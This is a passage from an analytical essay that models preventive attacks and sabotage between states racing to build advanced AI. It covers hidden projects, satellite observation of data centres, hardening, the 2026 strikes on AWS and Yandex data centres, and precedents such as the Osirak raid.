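A laggard may attack a leader that has actually stopped advancing, and how often it does so depends on how likely it is to detect a leader that hasn't stopped. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace is no longer guaranteed when a state can arm in secret.

### Why neither trust nor attack is stable

If the leader in the worked example promises not to race and the laggard believes it, the leader gets 3.2 by keeping the promise (0.6 now and 2.6 later). If it secretly achieves a shift of 0.3 instead, it gets 4.4 (0.6 now and 3.8 later). The leader therefore gains by cheating if the laggard always trusts it, and the laggard ends up with 0.6 instead of the 1.8 it expected.

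If the laggard always attacks, the leader gets 2.8 from the war however it has behaved, so it gains nothing by complying. But if a secret project costs money, the leader would lose by cheating. A laggard that realised this would see no point in attacking and would go back to trusting the leader, and the leader would again gain by cheating.

The leader could try to calm the laggard by giving it everything at stake in the present. The laggard would then get 2.4 if the leader is honest and 1.2 if the leader has a hidden project, so it would still prefer war if it thought a hidden project was more likely than not.

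An honest leader would not make that offer, because it would keep only 2.6 and could get 2.8 by fighting. A leader with a secret project would make it, because it expects 3.8 later. An unusually generous offer therefore gives the laggard reason to suspect a hidden project. An honest leader would give up at most 0.8 of the present, and on those terms the laggard attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above one in three.

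### Attacks on an innocent leader

Debs and Monteiro work out what happens when neither state can predict the other. In their model, the laggard either finds proof of a secret project or finds nothing, and it never mistakes an innocent leader for a guilty one. Let p be its chance of finding a project in time. Suppose a project costs the leader 0.3, and an honest leader gives up 0.8 of the present. If p is below 75%, their formulas give:

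Chance that the leader arms: 1/(p + 3(1 − p))

Chance that a laggard which finds nothing attacks anyway: 1 − 0.25/(1 − p)

The 3 is the leader's gain from the shift (1.2) divided by the total cost of war (0.4), and the 0.25 is the cost of the project divided by the same gain.

| Chance of detecting a secret project | Leader arms | Laggard attacks without evidence | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against an innocent leader |
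|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| 25% | 40% | 67% | 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Neither government has to toss coins. The percentages describe how unpredictable each must be to leave the other without a better option.

If the laggard can detect nothing, two-thirds of its wars are against a leader that kept its promise. The laggard starts these wars because it would have found nothing even if the leader had broken its promise, not because of false alarms.

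Better detection makes war less likely, but unevenly. At first the leader arms more often, because a search that finds nothing reassures the laggard more and so makes an attack less likely. When the chance of detection is just below 75%, war still breaks out about half the time, almost always after the laggard has caught the leader arming. At 75%, a secret project is no longer worthwhile for the leader, and the risk of war disappears. Modest improvements in intelligence may therefore achieve little unless they bring the chance of detection close to 75%.

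A leader in an AI race with no hidden project would like to prove that it has none, but no document can show that a project does not exist. Proving what one does possess is easier, and states can sometimes do it. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives the example of Bismarck, who showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria in 1887.

In a version of the model that repeats indefinitely, Debs and Monteiro let the laggard discourage secret arming by offering the leader better terms for as long as no project comes to light. But these concessions also make war more attractive to the laggard, because a war would end them. The concessions needed may exceed what the laggard saves by avoiding war. Patience doesn't reliably help, because a patient leader gives more weight to the lasting gains from arming and demands more in return for giving them up.

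The repeated version also covers attacks that only delay a programme. A shorter delay makes an attack harder for the laggard to justify. If the delay is short enough and detection is poor, the leader arms and the laggard tolerates it, so peace holds but on worse terms for the laggard.

### When a state is tempted to arm too little

States that can hide their arms are also tempted to spend less on them. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) summarises a model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which rivals choose between war and peace without seeing each other's arms. If some level of arms guaranteed peace, a state could avoid buying those arms and still have peace, because its rival would not notice. Its rival can anticipate this, so no level of arms can guarantee peace.

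In an AI race, this problem would affect the laggard's sabotage force. If the leader always believed the force worked, the laggard could save money by letting it decay. A leader that suspected this might decide to test the force. Since the leader may be hiding its progress and the laggard may be hiding the state of its force, uncertainty about either can lead to conflict.

Jackson and Morelli's model shows that seeing each other's arms may not be enough to keep states at peace. Two states choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices and then decide whether to fight. Some risk of war remains unless the cost of war is very low or very high. If both states were armed and certain of peace, one of them could cut its spending slightly without provoking an attack, so the arrangement would not be stable. Jackson and Morelli contrast this with Powell's earlier model, in which states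 take turns to arm and peace lasts.

The basic model leaves out bargaining, and peace is more likely when states can reach binding settlements. For AI, the model implies that seeing a rival's programme helps most when it happens early enough for a state to respond before the programme produces results.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the most visible part of an AI programme. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a project that uses satellite images to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest sites. The research group judged from an image taken on 26 September 2025 that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational.

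Outsiders can also see when construction falls behind. SynMax, a satellite-data company, looked at signs such as cleared land and new foundations and concluded that roughly 40% of American AI data-centre projects may be late, according to a 2026 newsletter, *Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as an independent check on what companies publish. If private groups can do this with commercial images, a major power's intelligence service can presumably do better.

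Smaller sites are easier to miss. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. Some naval reactors produce that much electricity, so a state might be able to power a secret site without the public grid. Surveillance may also fail to distinguish an underground data centre from other underground construction.

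Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s hard to hide, though it does not rule out a secret one. It uses production figures to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be that large only if nearly all of those chips were in one place.

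*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in underwater data centers. But few factories can make the pressure vessels needed, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so a rival would have a good chance of noticing the construction. The paper concludes that other ways of evading a treaty would be much easier.

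One way for the leader to hide its progress is to spread training over many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this method is becoming more successful, which makes secret training harder to find.

A hidden project that stays small may not matter much. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s if the trend continued. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would have 4% of that. If its small size cut the power shift in the example from 0.3 to 0.15, a laggard that received everything at stake in the present would have no reason to attack, even if certain that the project existed. A hidden cluster is therefore most dangerous if better methods can make up for the missing chips.

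### What outsiders cannot see

A leader may not need a secret building to hide its progress. Epoch AI acknowledges, in material that 404 Media quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. AI companies rent computing power, sometimes under secret agreements. From above, a data centre used to answer customers' questions could look much like one where AI systems are designing their successors.

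An implausible cover story might attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. But a company that already serves millions of customers could much more plausibly claim that it uses its chips to serve them.

AI companies used to disclose more about their research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. It urges companies to resume this practice. A rival would then know more about general progress, though a company could still keep its strongest model secret.

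Some officials already assume that their rivals hide their progress. In May 2025, Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told an audience that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and added, "We should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). A government that follows this advice literally will suspect a hidden project whatever its rival does, so an innocent rival has no way to reassure it. Suspicion can also make a government race as well as attack. The commission had already recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

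The leader's own government might not know how far its companies have progressed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies might automate AI research secretly because they fear nationalisation, and that a few months of such work might produce extremely powerful systems. One objection is that companies may need contact with customers to train powerful models, which would make secrecy harder. If a company did hide such work, its government could sincerely but wrongly deny that a project existed, so a laggard that knew this would have to discount even a sincere denial.

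A project's length matters as much as how well its owner hides it. Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. Its chance of discovering one that finishes in three months is only 27%. A project would have to last 14 months before the chance of discovery passed the 75% needed to deter the leader in the example.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They warn that an adversary could steal or surveil the models inside today's leading data centres. If they are right, China could learn far more about American progress by spying than from satellite images of the buildings. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, this weakness might make a Chinese attack on an innocent United States less likely.

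### The observability critique

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, applies these doubts directly to MAIM. AI Frontiers also published Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief. Arnold identifies four problems:

- **Misleading measures.** Computing power, chips and data centres may say little about how close a state is to superintelligence. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much.
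- **Speed.** Progress may come in bursts that finish before a rival notices them or decides what to do.
- **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American laboratories build advanced models, some of them at several sites. Each adds to the work of a foreign intelligence service.
- **Escalation through spying.** A state that watches a rival closely enough to judge its progress can also steal its methods. The rival will try to keep spies out and may spread false information to appear less advanced.

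Arnold's main evidence for the first problem is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American companies spent on comparable models, and attributed the savings partly to better algorithms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company's progress surprised many American national security officials.

The DeepSeek case shows that outsiders can misjudge a programme by looking mainly at its hardware, but it is weaker evidence about concealment. DeepSeek released the model openly, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had caught up with American ones, not that it had pulled far ahead in secret.

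Arnold thinks that either overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could lead to disaster. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China was too strong to stop. Arnold's laggard, unlike Debs and Monteiro's, can find evidence that wrongly suggests a rival is pursuing superintelligence.

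For example, suppose one in ten large new sites is for a dangerous project, and a warning sign appears at 80% of the dangerous sites and 20% of the ordinary ones. When the laggard sees the sign, the chance that the site is dangerous is only 31%. If sabotage would halve a power shift of 0.3 but leave the laggard 0.1 worse off, the laggard does better by attacking whenever that chance is above 17%. It would therefore attack, and more than two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary data centres.

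The leader might also attack first. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state close to superintelligence expects its rival to discover its progress and strike, so it strikes before the rival can. The leader would then have a pre-emptive motive, in addition to the laggard's preventive one.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer as Rehman and colleagues, that any race to superintelligence carries these risks. They add that states would prefer being able to see and disrupt each other's projects to an all-out race in which they could do neither.

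Neither point answers Arnold's objection that a threat that depends on observing the leader's progress fails if rivals can't observe it. A leader that expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear the threat, even if an open race would be more dangerous. As for speed, even a recursion that took a few months might finish before a rival detected it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about dispersal is stronger if frontier AI continues to need very large data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help if development later becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. He does not reject MAIM, but he wants states to track a wider range of signs and agree on clear thresholds for action.

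Arnold also expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate than Western ones, even though Chinese companies release many models openly. He points to lax security at Western laboratories and to Chinese companies' close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If he is right, mutual observation would work better when the United States leads than when China does.

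### A hidden target is hard to sabotage

Concealment weakens a threat of sabotage more than a threat of war. A laggard can go to war with the leader without knowing where its secret project is, but it has to find the project to sabotage it. Otherwise it can only attack visible data centres, which may not be part of the project, or punish the leader in some other way.

As in the earlier example, the leader offers the whole present and sabotage costs the laggard 0.1. Sabotage still halves a shift of 0.3, but now only if it reaches the hidden project.

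| Chance that sabotage reaches the project, if there is one | Suspicion at which the laggard sabotages | Suspicion at which it goes to war |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% | 56% |
| 25% | Never | 50% |

*Suspicion is the chance the laggard gives to the existence of a hidden project.*

A laggard that knows where to strike chooses sabotage instead of war across a wide range of suspicion levels. If it has only a one-in-four chance of reaching the project, sabotage is never its best choice, and it goes to war at the same level of suspicion as a laggard that cannot sabotage. Secrecy can therefore lead to a war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

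Sabotaging a visible AI project may also prompt the leader to hide the next one. Iraq, for example, turned to a covert nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

### When better information brings an attack forward

More information can increase the risk of war if the laggard has been too relaxed. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is building up a shift of 0.3, and the leader offers it the whole present. Waiting is worth 1.92 to the laggard, so it does not attack. Now suppose that, after the leader has chosen whether to build up, the laggard acquires a perfect source inside the leader's laboratories. If the laggard's estimate was right, there is a 40% chance that the source reports a buildup and the laggard attacks.

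The laggard's expected payoff rises to 2.16, but the chance of war rises from zero to 40%. If the laggard had begun with a suspicion of 60%, the same source would make war less likely, because a laggard that would otherwise have attacked in every case would hold back in the 40% of cases in which the leader is innocent.

This may matter for China, where most experts expect AI to develop gradually, according to accounts that Mazarr cites. A stolen document describing an American intelligence recursion could alarm Beijing more than years of satellite images of data centres. It could also reveal how little time was left, which would encourage Chinese leaders to attack early instead of waiting for diplomacy.

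The leader is deterred by the laggard's ability to see its programme only if it knows about that ability in advance. If the laggard learns of the programme from a spy the leader does not know about, the leader has had no reason to change course, and the laggard's only choices by then are to accept the programme or attack.

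## What happens if the leader hardens its facilities?

A leader that cannot hide its AI programme can make it harder to damage by improving security, burying or dispersing its data centres, keeping spare capacity or installing air defences. These measures reduce what the laggard can achieve by sabotage. If the laggard accepts peace only because it has the option of sabotage, protecting the programme may cause a war.

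### A second power shift

Suppose that sabotage would remove 60% of the 0.3 shift in the worked example and would cost the laggard nothing. A shift of 0.12 remains, and the best peaceful outcome is worth 1.92 to the laggard. War is worth 1.8, so peace holds. The leader then hardens its data centres until sabotage would remove only 40% of the shift. The remaining shift is 0.18, and the best peaceful outcome is worth 1.68 to the laggard. This is less than the value of war, so the laggard goes to war.

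Hardening reduces the laggard's ability to sabotage, which is a bargaining asset, without making the leader's AI more powerful. A laggard that cannot sabotage can expect 0.2 of the future. The ability to remove 60% of the shift raises this to 0.92, and hardening lowers it to 0.68. The leader gains the 0.24 that the laggard loses, so it has a motive to harden whenever the work costs less than that.

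A laggard that expects the leader to harden its facilities has reason to act before the work is finished. It could go to war, or it could sabotage the programme immediately instead of holding the threat in reserve. Immediate sabotage gives it a payoff of 1.92 minus the cost of the attack, so war is better if that cost is above 0.12. The leader may also respond to early sabotage by rebuilding what it loses in a hardened form.

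The leader would rather avoid both, because it can expect 2.8 from a war but 3.2 from a settlement that gives the laggard just enough to stop it fighting. It might therefore promise not to harden. But once the laggard has settled and missed its best chance to attack, the leader can harden anyway and gain the extra 0.24. At first, the problem was that nobody would believe the leader's promise to share. Its vulnerability would have made that promise credible, but it cannot credibly promise to stay vulnerable.

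The laggard may doubt that the new defences will work. If it has to decide before finding out, it goes to war only if it thinks the defences are more likely than not to reduce sabotage from 60% to 40%. If it can test the defences and still fight before power shifts, it doesn't need to hurry.

### How hardening differs from the original shift

Burying or dispersing a large data centre requires long construction work that satellites can watch, so the laggard can respond in stages instead of choosing between trust and war at the start. In the example, it can tolerate sabotage becoming less effective, from 60% to 50%, and has time to protest before the leader goes further. The margin is smaller if sabotage is costly. At a cost of 0.1, sabotage has to remove 58% of the shift, so the laggard could not tolerate even modest protection.

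Better computer security gives less warning. The laggard might learn of it only when a route into the leader's systems stops working, or when its attack fails.

The expense of hardening also helps to keep the peace. If the leader diverts so much money and effort to protection that its AI programme shifts power by 0.25 instead of 0.3, sabotage that removes 40% of that shift leaves 0.15, and the laggard has no reason to prefer war. Delaney similarly argues that defending American AI against attack would take enough time, effort and money that China might catch up.

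Hardening is weaker evidence of bad intentions than a secret AI project would be. The leader has other enemies, including criminals and hostile states that are not in the race, and a building that resists their attacks will also resist the laggard's. This makes a promise to stay vulnerable harder to keep, because keeping it would leave the leader exposed to those other enemies too. But hardening weakens the laggard's bargaining position whatever the leader's motive.

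In the example, the laggard never fights if war would do it harm of 1.0 or more, and hardening only leaves it with worse terms. This seems to me the more likely outcome between nuclear powers. In that case, earlier sabotage is a more realistic danger than war.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

There was little evidence about how a large data centre recovers from a military attack until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry research body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

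The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another damaged a site in Bahrain by exploding nearby. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Two of the three availability zones in the UAE went offline. Each zone is a group of one or more data centres that AWS keeps separate so that a fault in one zone does not stop them all.

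The expected recovery time kept growing. In early March, AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole Bahrain region went offline. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that, at the end of April, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several more months.

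On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is still replacing infrastructure in the UAE and will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) contained no later news of a recovery.

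The drones may have destroyed few servers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a second-hand Czech account, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. The document lists 14 server racks out of service and five more affected at the worst-damaged building in Dubai. If those figures are right, the long outage was due more to problems with the building, its power and its cooling than to lost servers.

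Eight months is still a poor guide to how fast a leader could rebuild at home. Centrum.cz reports that further drone attacks interrupted the repairs and that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it harder to bring in heavy equipment. AWS could also serve its customers from other countries, so it may have had less reason to hurry than a government rebuilding its most important AI project.

The backup arrangements worked only in part. AWS's design relies on separate zones not failing together. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". But most customers had moved their work to other regions before Bahrain went offline. Careem, which runs a popular app in the Middle East, moved its services in one night.

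A laggard planning sabotage would care about this difference between stopping a site and stopping its work. The Gulf sites have been out of service for longer than the six months Delaney uses as his test of an effective attack, yet nothing suggests that American AI development lost even one month. They were ordinary cloud facilities, and their work could move to other sites. A frontier training run would be harder to move, because few other sites have enough chips.

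A laggard would also face a different choice from Iran's. Iran was already at war with the United States, and it struck sites in third countries less than 200 miles from its own territory. Its attacks are good evidence that data centres are physically easy to damage, but weak evidence that a state at peace would order missile strikes on the American mainland.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

Ukrainian attacks on the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026 came closer to hitting an AI programme. According to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026), drones struck three of the company's six data centres in less than a week, and two shut down completely. One of the centres that shut down reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models.

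RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* says that the repairs will reportedly take months. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) claims that all three supercomputers are out of action and that, because of sanctions, replacing the damaged AI chips will take years. The article is a Ukrainian outlet's summary of another publication's investigation, so these claims need confirmation. The reasoning about sanctions is plausible, but it would not apply to a leader that can freely buy the best chips.

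Ukraine's strikes seem to have been retaliation rather than an attempt to hold back Russian AI. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that President Zelensky called one of them "our tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. It also quotes an analyst who thought Yandex could move some of its load to other sites, but not if the attacks continued. A third site was hit within days. A laggard able to attack repeatedly could thus use up the leader's spare capacity, if it were willing to risk retaliation each time.

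### What the leader can do to protect itself

The Gulf states have responded to the strikes mainly by changing how they build. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the region has generally continued, despite higher insurance costs and renewed Iranian threats. Some foreign companies may be more hesitant. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the UAE's largest planned site.

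The UAE's planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows what hardening might involve. The 5-gigawatt campus was to cover 26 square kilometres. In September 2026, people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first gigawatt would go ahead on the original site with extra protection. Officials were also considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

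All this is still a proposal. EnterpriseAM wrote in late October that the government had not settled on the new design. The effect on cost and timing is unknown, though G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, says work is going to plan. The plans have not stayed secret. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map of the first site, which was not public knowledge at the time.

UAE officials have discussed building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. This is feasible at some scale, since smaller data centres already operate in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. A gigawatt site would be much larger, and it would still need power and cooling from outside. An AI data centre costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to the Wall Street Journal report, before any extra cost of burial. States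 have buried other valuable programmes, such as Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, without putting them beyond attack.

Suppose the leader's programme runs on five equal sites, and the laggard can disable any three. If the power shift is proportional to the computing capacity that survives, sabotage removes 60% of the shift. If the leader spreads the same capacity over eight sites, three attacks remove only 38%. Dispersal would therefore be enough to cause war in the example.

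Building data centres at several sites is easier than splitting one training run between them, because the chips in a run have to exchange results constantly. Yandex had several data centres, but most of its AI supercomputers were apparently at one of them. Delaney mentions distributed training as one way the United States might keep racing under attack. If distributed training becomes practical for the largest models, the leader could gain a good deal of protection from sites it already has.

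Keeping an idle copy of a large site as spare capacity is very expensive, at $50 billion per gigawatt. The leader could more cheaply use the same chips to serve customers in normal times and switch them to training after an attack. Mueller observes in his chapter for the Perry World House volume that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. A leader can therefore become harder to sabotage as its AI business grows, without making any decision that a rival could call hardening.

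Delaney calls the highest standard of protection against spies and hackers "cybersecurity level 5". Gladstone AI's warning about spying on the leading data centres suggests that companies are far from reaching it. Mueller notes that protecting a building from a missile, software from a hacker and an employee from bribery are very different tasks. An attacker can choose whichever target remains weak. If the laggard has five equally good ways to stop a project and needs only one, it loses nothing when the leader blocks four.

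Some companies have proposed putting data centres in space. Drones and human saboteurs could not reach them there, but they would still be vulnerable to attack by other states. Other states can track satellites, and China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed one of their own in a test.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller groups the ways of preventing an attack on AI development into three approaches. The leader can protect its programme so that an attack is unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate, or it can reassure the rival and reward it for not attacking.

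Protection doesn't depend on the rival believing any promise or threat, but the leader has to spend money and accept slower progress in advance. Companies may resist giving up efficiency to guard against dangers they don't take seriously.

Mueller also points out that protection is a poor deterrent when an attacker has little to lose, because even a small chance of success makes an attack worth trying. Suppose war is not an option for the laggard and carrying out sabotage subtracts 0.1 from its payoff. It will attempt sabotage as long as this removes more than about 8% of the 0.3 shift. Hardening that reduces the share removed from 60% to 40% would make the attack less useful but would not prevent it.

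Retaliation may be cheaper for the leader than hardening, since the leader already pays for large armed forces. Mueller thinks threatening equal damage to the rival's AI sector would not be enough, because a state losing the race might welcome that exchange. He expects nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks, but not attacks so limited or well hidden that retaliation seems unlikely. Protection and retaliation can support each other, because the leader has to threaten more harm than the laggard would gain from sabotage, and protection reduces that gain. The laggard's net gain falls from 0.62 when sabotage is 60% effective to 0.38 when it is 40% effective.

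A leader that prevents sabotage by hardening its facilities still has to prevent war. The laggard would then get at most 1.2 from peace, compared with 1.8 from fighting. Mueller considers major war between great powers the easiest kind of attack to deter, because the harm it would do is so obvious. If he is right, the leader can safely take away the laggard's option of sabotage. But this is reckless if the laggard thinks it could keep a war limited.

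Reassurance could include technology exchanges between companies, openness about AI projects, or leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose. Mueller says vulnerability would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage to restrain the leader. He doubts the United States could easily arrange this, given the scale of its AI industry and the number of private companies involved.

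The approaches also conflict. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Even a data centre's location can serve only one of them. He mentions that a state could place likely targets near civilians to make its threat of retaliation more convincing, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite.

Mueller is more optimistic about many other measures. He argues that most ways of protecting an AI industry give a state little offensive power, so they should not make a rival feel much less secure. This is true of a rival that fears an attack, but not of one that relies on sabotage to limit the leader's gains, because protection takes away that rival's security even if the leader gains no weapons. Mueller also calls the ability to trace covert attacks clearly desirable, but better tracing has the same effect as hardening on a laggard that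 counts on staying anonymous.

### If only missiles remain

If the leader protected itself very well, its rival could threaten it only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns of this situation.

The worked example gives one reason this would be unstable. Suppose missile strikes would remove 80% of the shift, covert sabotage lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.1, and a nuclear war would lower it by 10. The laggard has already ruled out a general war, and the only drawback of a missile strike it considers is the chance of starting a nuclear war.

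| Part of the shift that covert sabotage removes | Laggard's best result without missiles | Highest chance of nuclear war at which it prefers missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.82 | 3.4% |
| 40% | 1.58 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 1.34 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 1.20 | 9.6% |

As covert sabotage becomes less useful, the laggard will accept a greater nuclear risk to stop the leader. This makes its missile threat more believable, but also more dangerous if the leader misjudges it. The laggard also loses the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which could have shown the leader it was serious before anyone fired a missile.

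Air defences and burial might weaken the missile threat too. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could still damage the power grid and electronics widely enough to set AI development back by years. A leader that had protected itself against everything else might race anyway, having concluded that the laggard would never launch such an attack. It would then be relying on its rival to accept permanent inferiority when the only alternative left was nuclear attack.

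In reply to the general worry about hardening, Delaney argues that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that changing this would be slow and expensive. The UAE's experience supports him. It had money and a strong reason to protect its sites, and an enemy had already attacked, yet its plans were still unsettled more than seven months later. If superintelligence arrived within two or three years, the largest American data centres might still be above ground and easy to find. That might be long enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who ask only that the threat of sabotage work for "some years".

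Some defenses will improve faster than others. A company can probably strengthen its computer security, perhaps with help from increasingly capable AI, faster than it can move a gigawatt of chips into a mountain. The laggard could therefore lose the option of cyberattacks, its safest forms of sabotage, while the buildings remain exposed to missiles. Stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, as Delaney suggests to supporters of MAIM, would reduce this danger but leave the leader's most valuable technology easier to steal.

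## What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes?

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it getting ahead. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which were meant to limit a rival's future power. In most of these, a stronger state was trying to stop a weaker one from catching up, whereas in MAIM the laggard threatens the leader.

A state considering sabotage would want to know, for each case, whether outsiders could see the programme, how long the attack delayed it, whether the target then hid its work, and whether a wider war followed.

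| Case | Could outsiders see it? | Delay | Did it move out of sight? | Wider war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes, under inspection | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Only through intelligence | No known rebuilding | None known | No |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Yes, under inspection | Disputed, up to two years | A buried plant was already under construction | No |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Mostly, until the strikes | Disputed, from months to years | Inspectors lost access | Yes |
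| China, 1960s (no attack) | Partly | Four or five years expected | Expected | Feared |

### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. The raid took less than two minutes, and Israel suffered no casualties. Reiter notes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that faith in limited strikes on nuclear programmes rests largely on this one raid.

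Israel had tried covert methods first. Reiter writes that Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores at a French factory in April 1979, and may have killed scientists working for Iraq. The project continued, and two years later Israel launched an air strike.

The reactor was unusually easy to watch. French technicians worked there continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were to visit as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and France would probably have noticed and cut off the fuel.

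Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make varied widely. Israel, which attacked it, had the highest estimate, at about 8 kg a year. France estimated about 4 kg and the CIA about 1 kg. An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories.

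Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed a delay of up to 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and had to turn to enriching uranium, which it had not mastered by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He also thinks Iraq would not have solved the problems of weapon design by 1991, even with the reactor.

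Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the Osirak attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, writing that in 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability several people have challenged.

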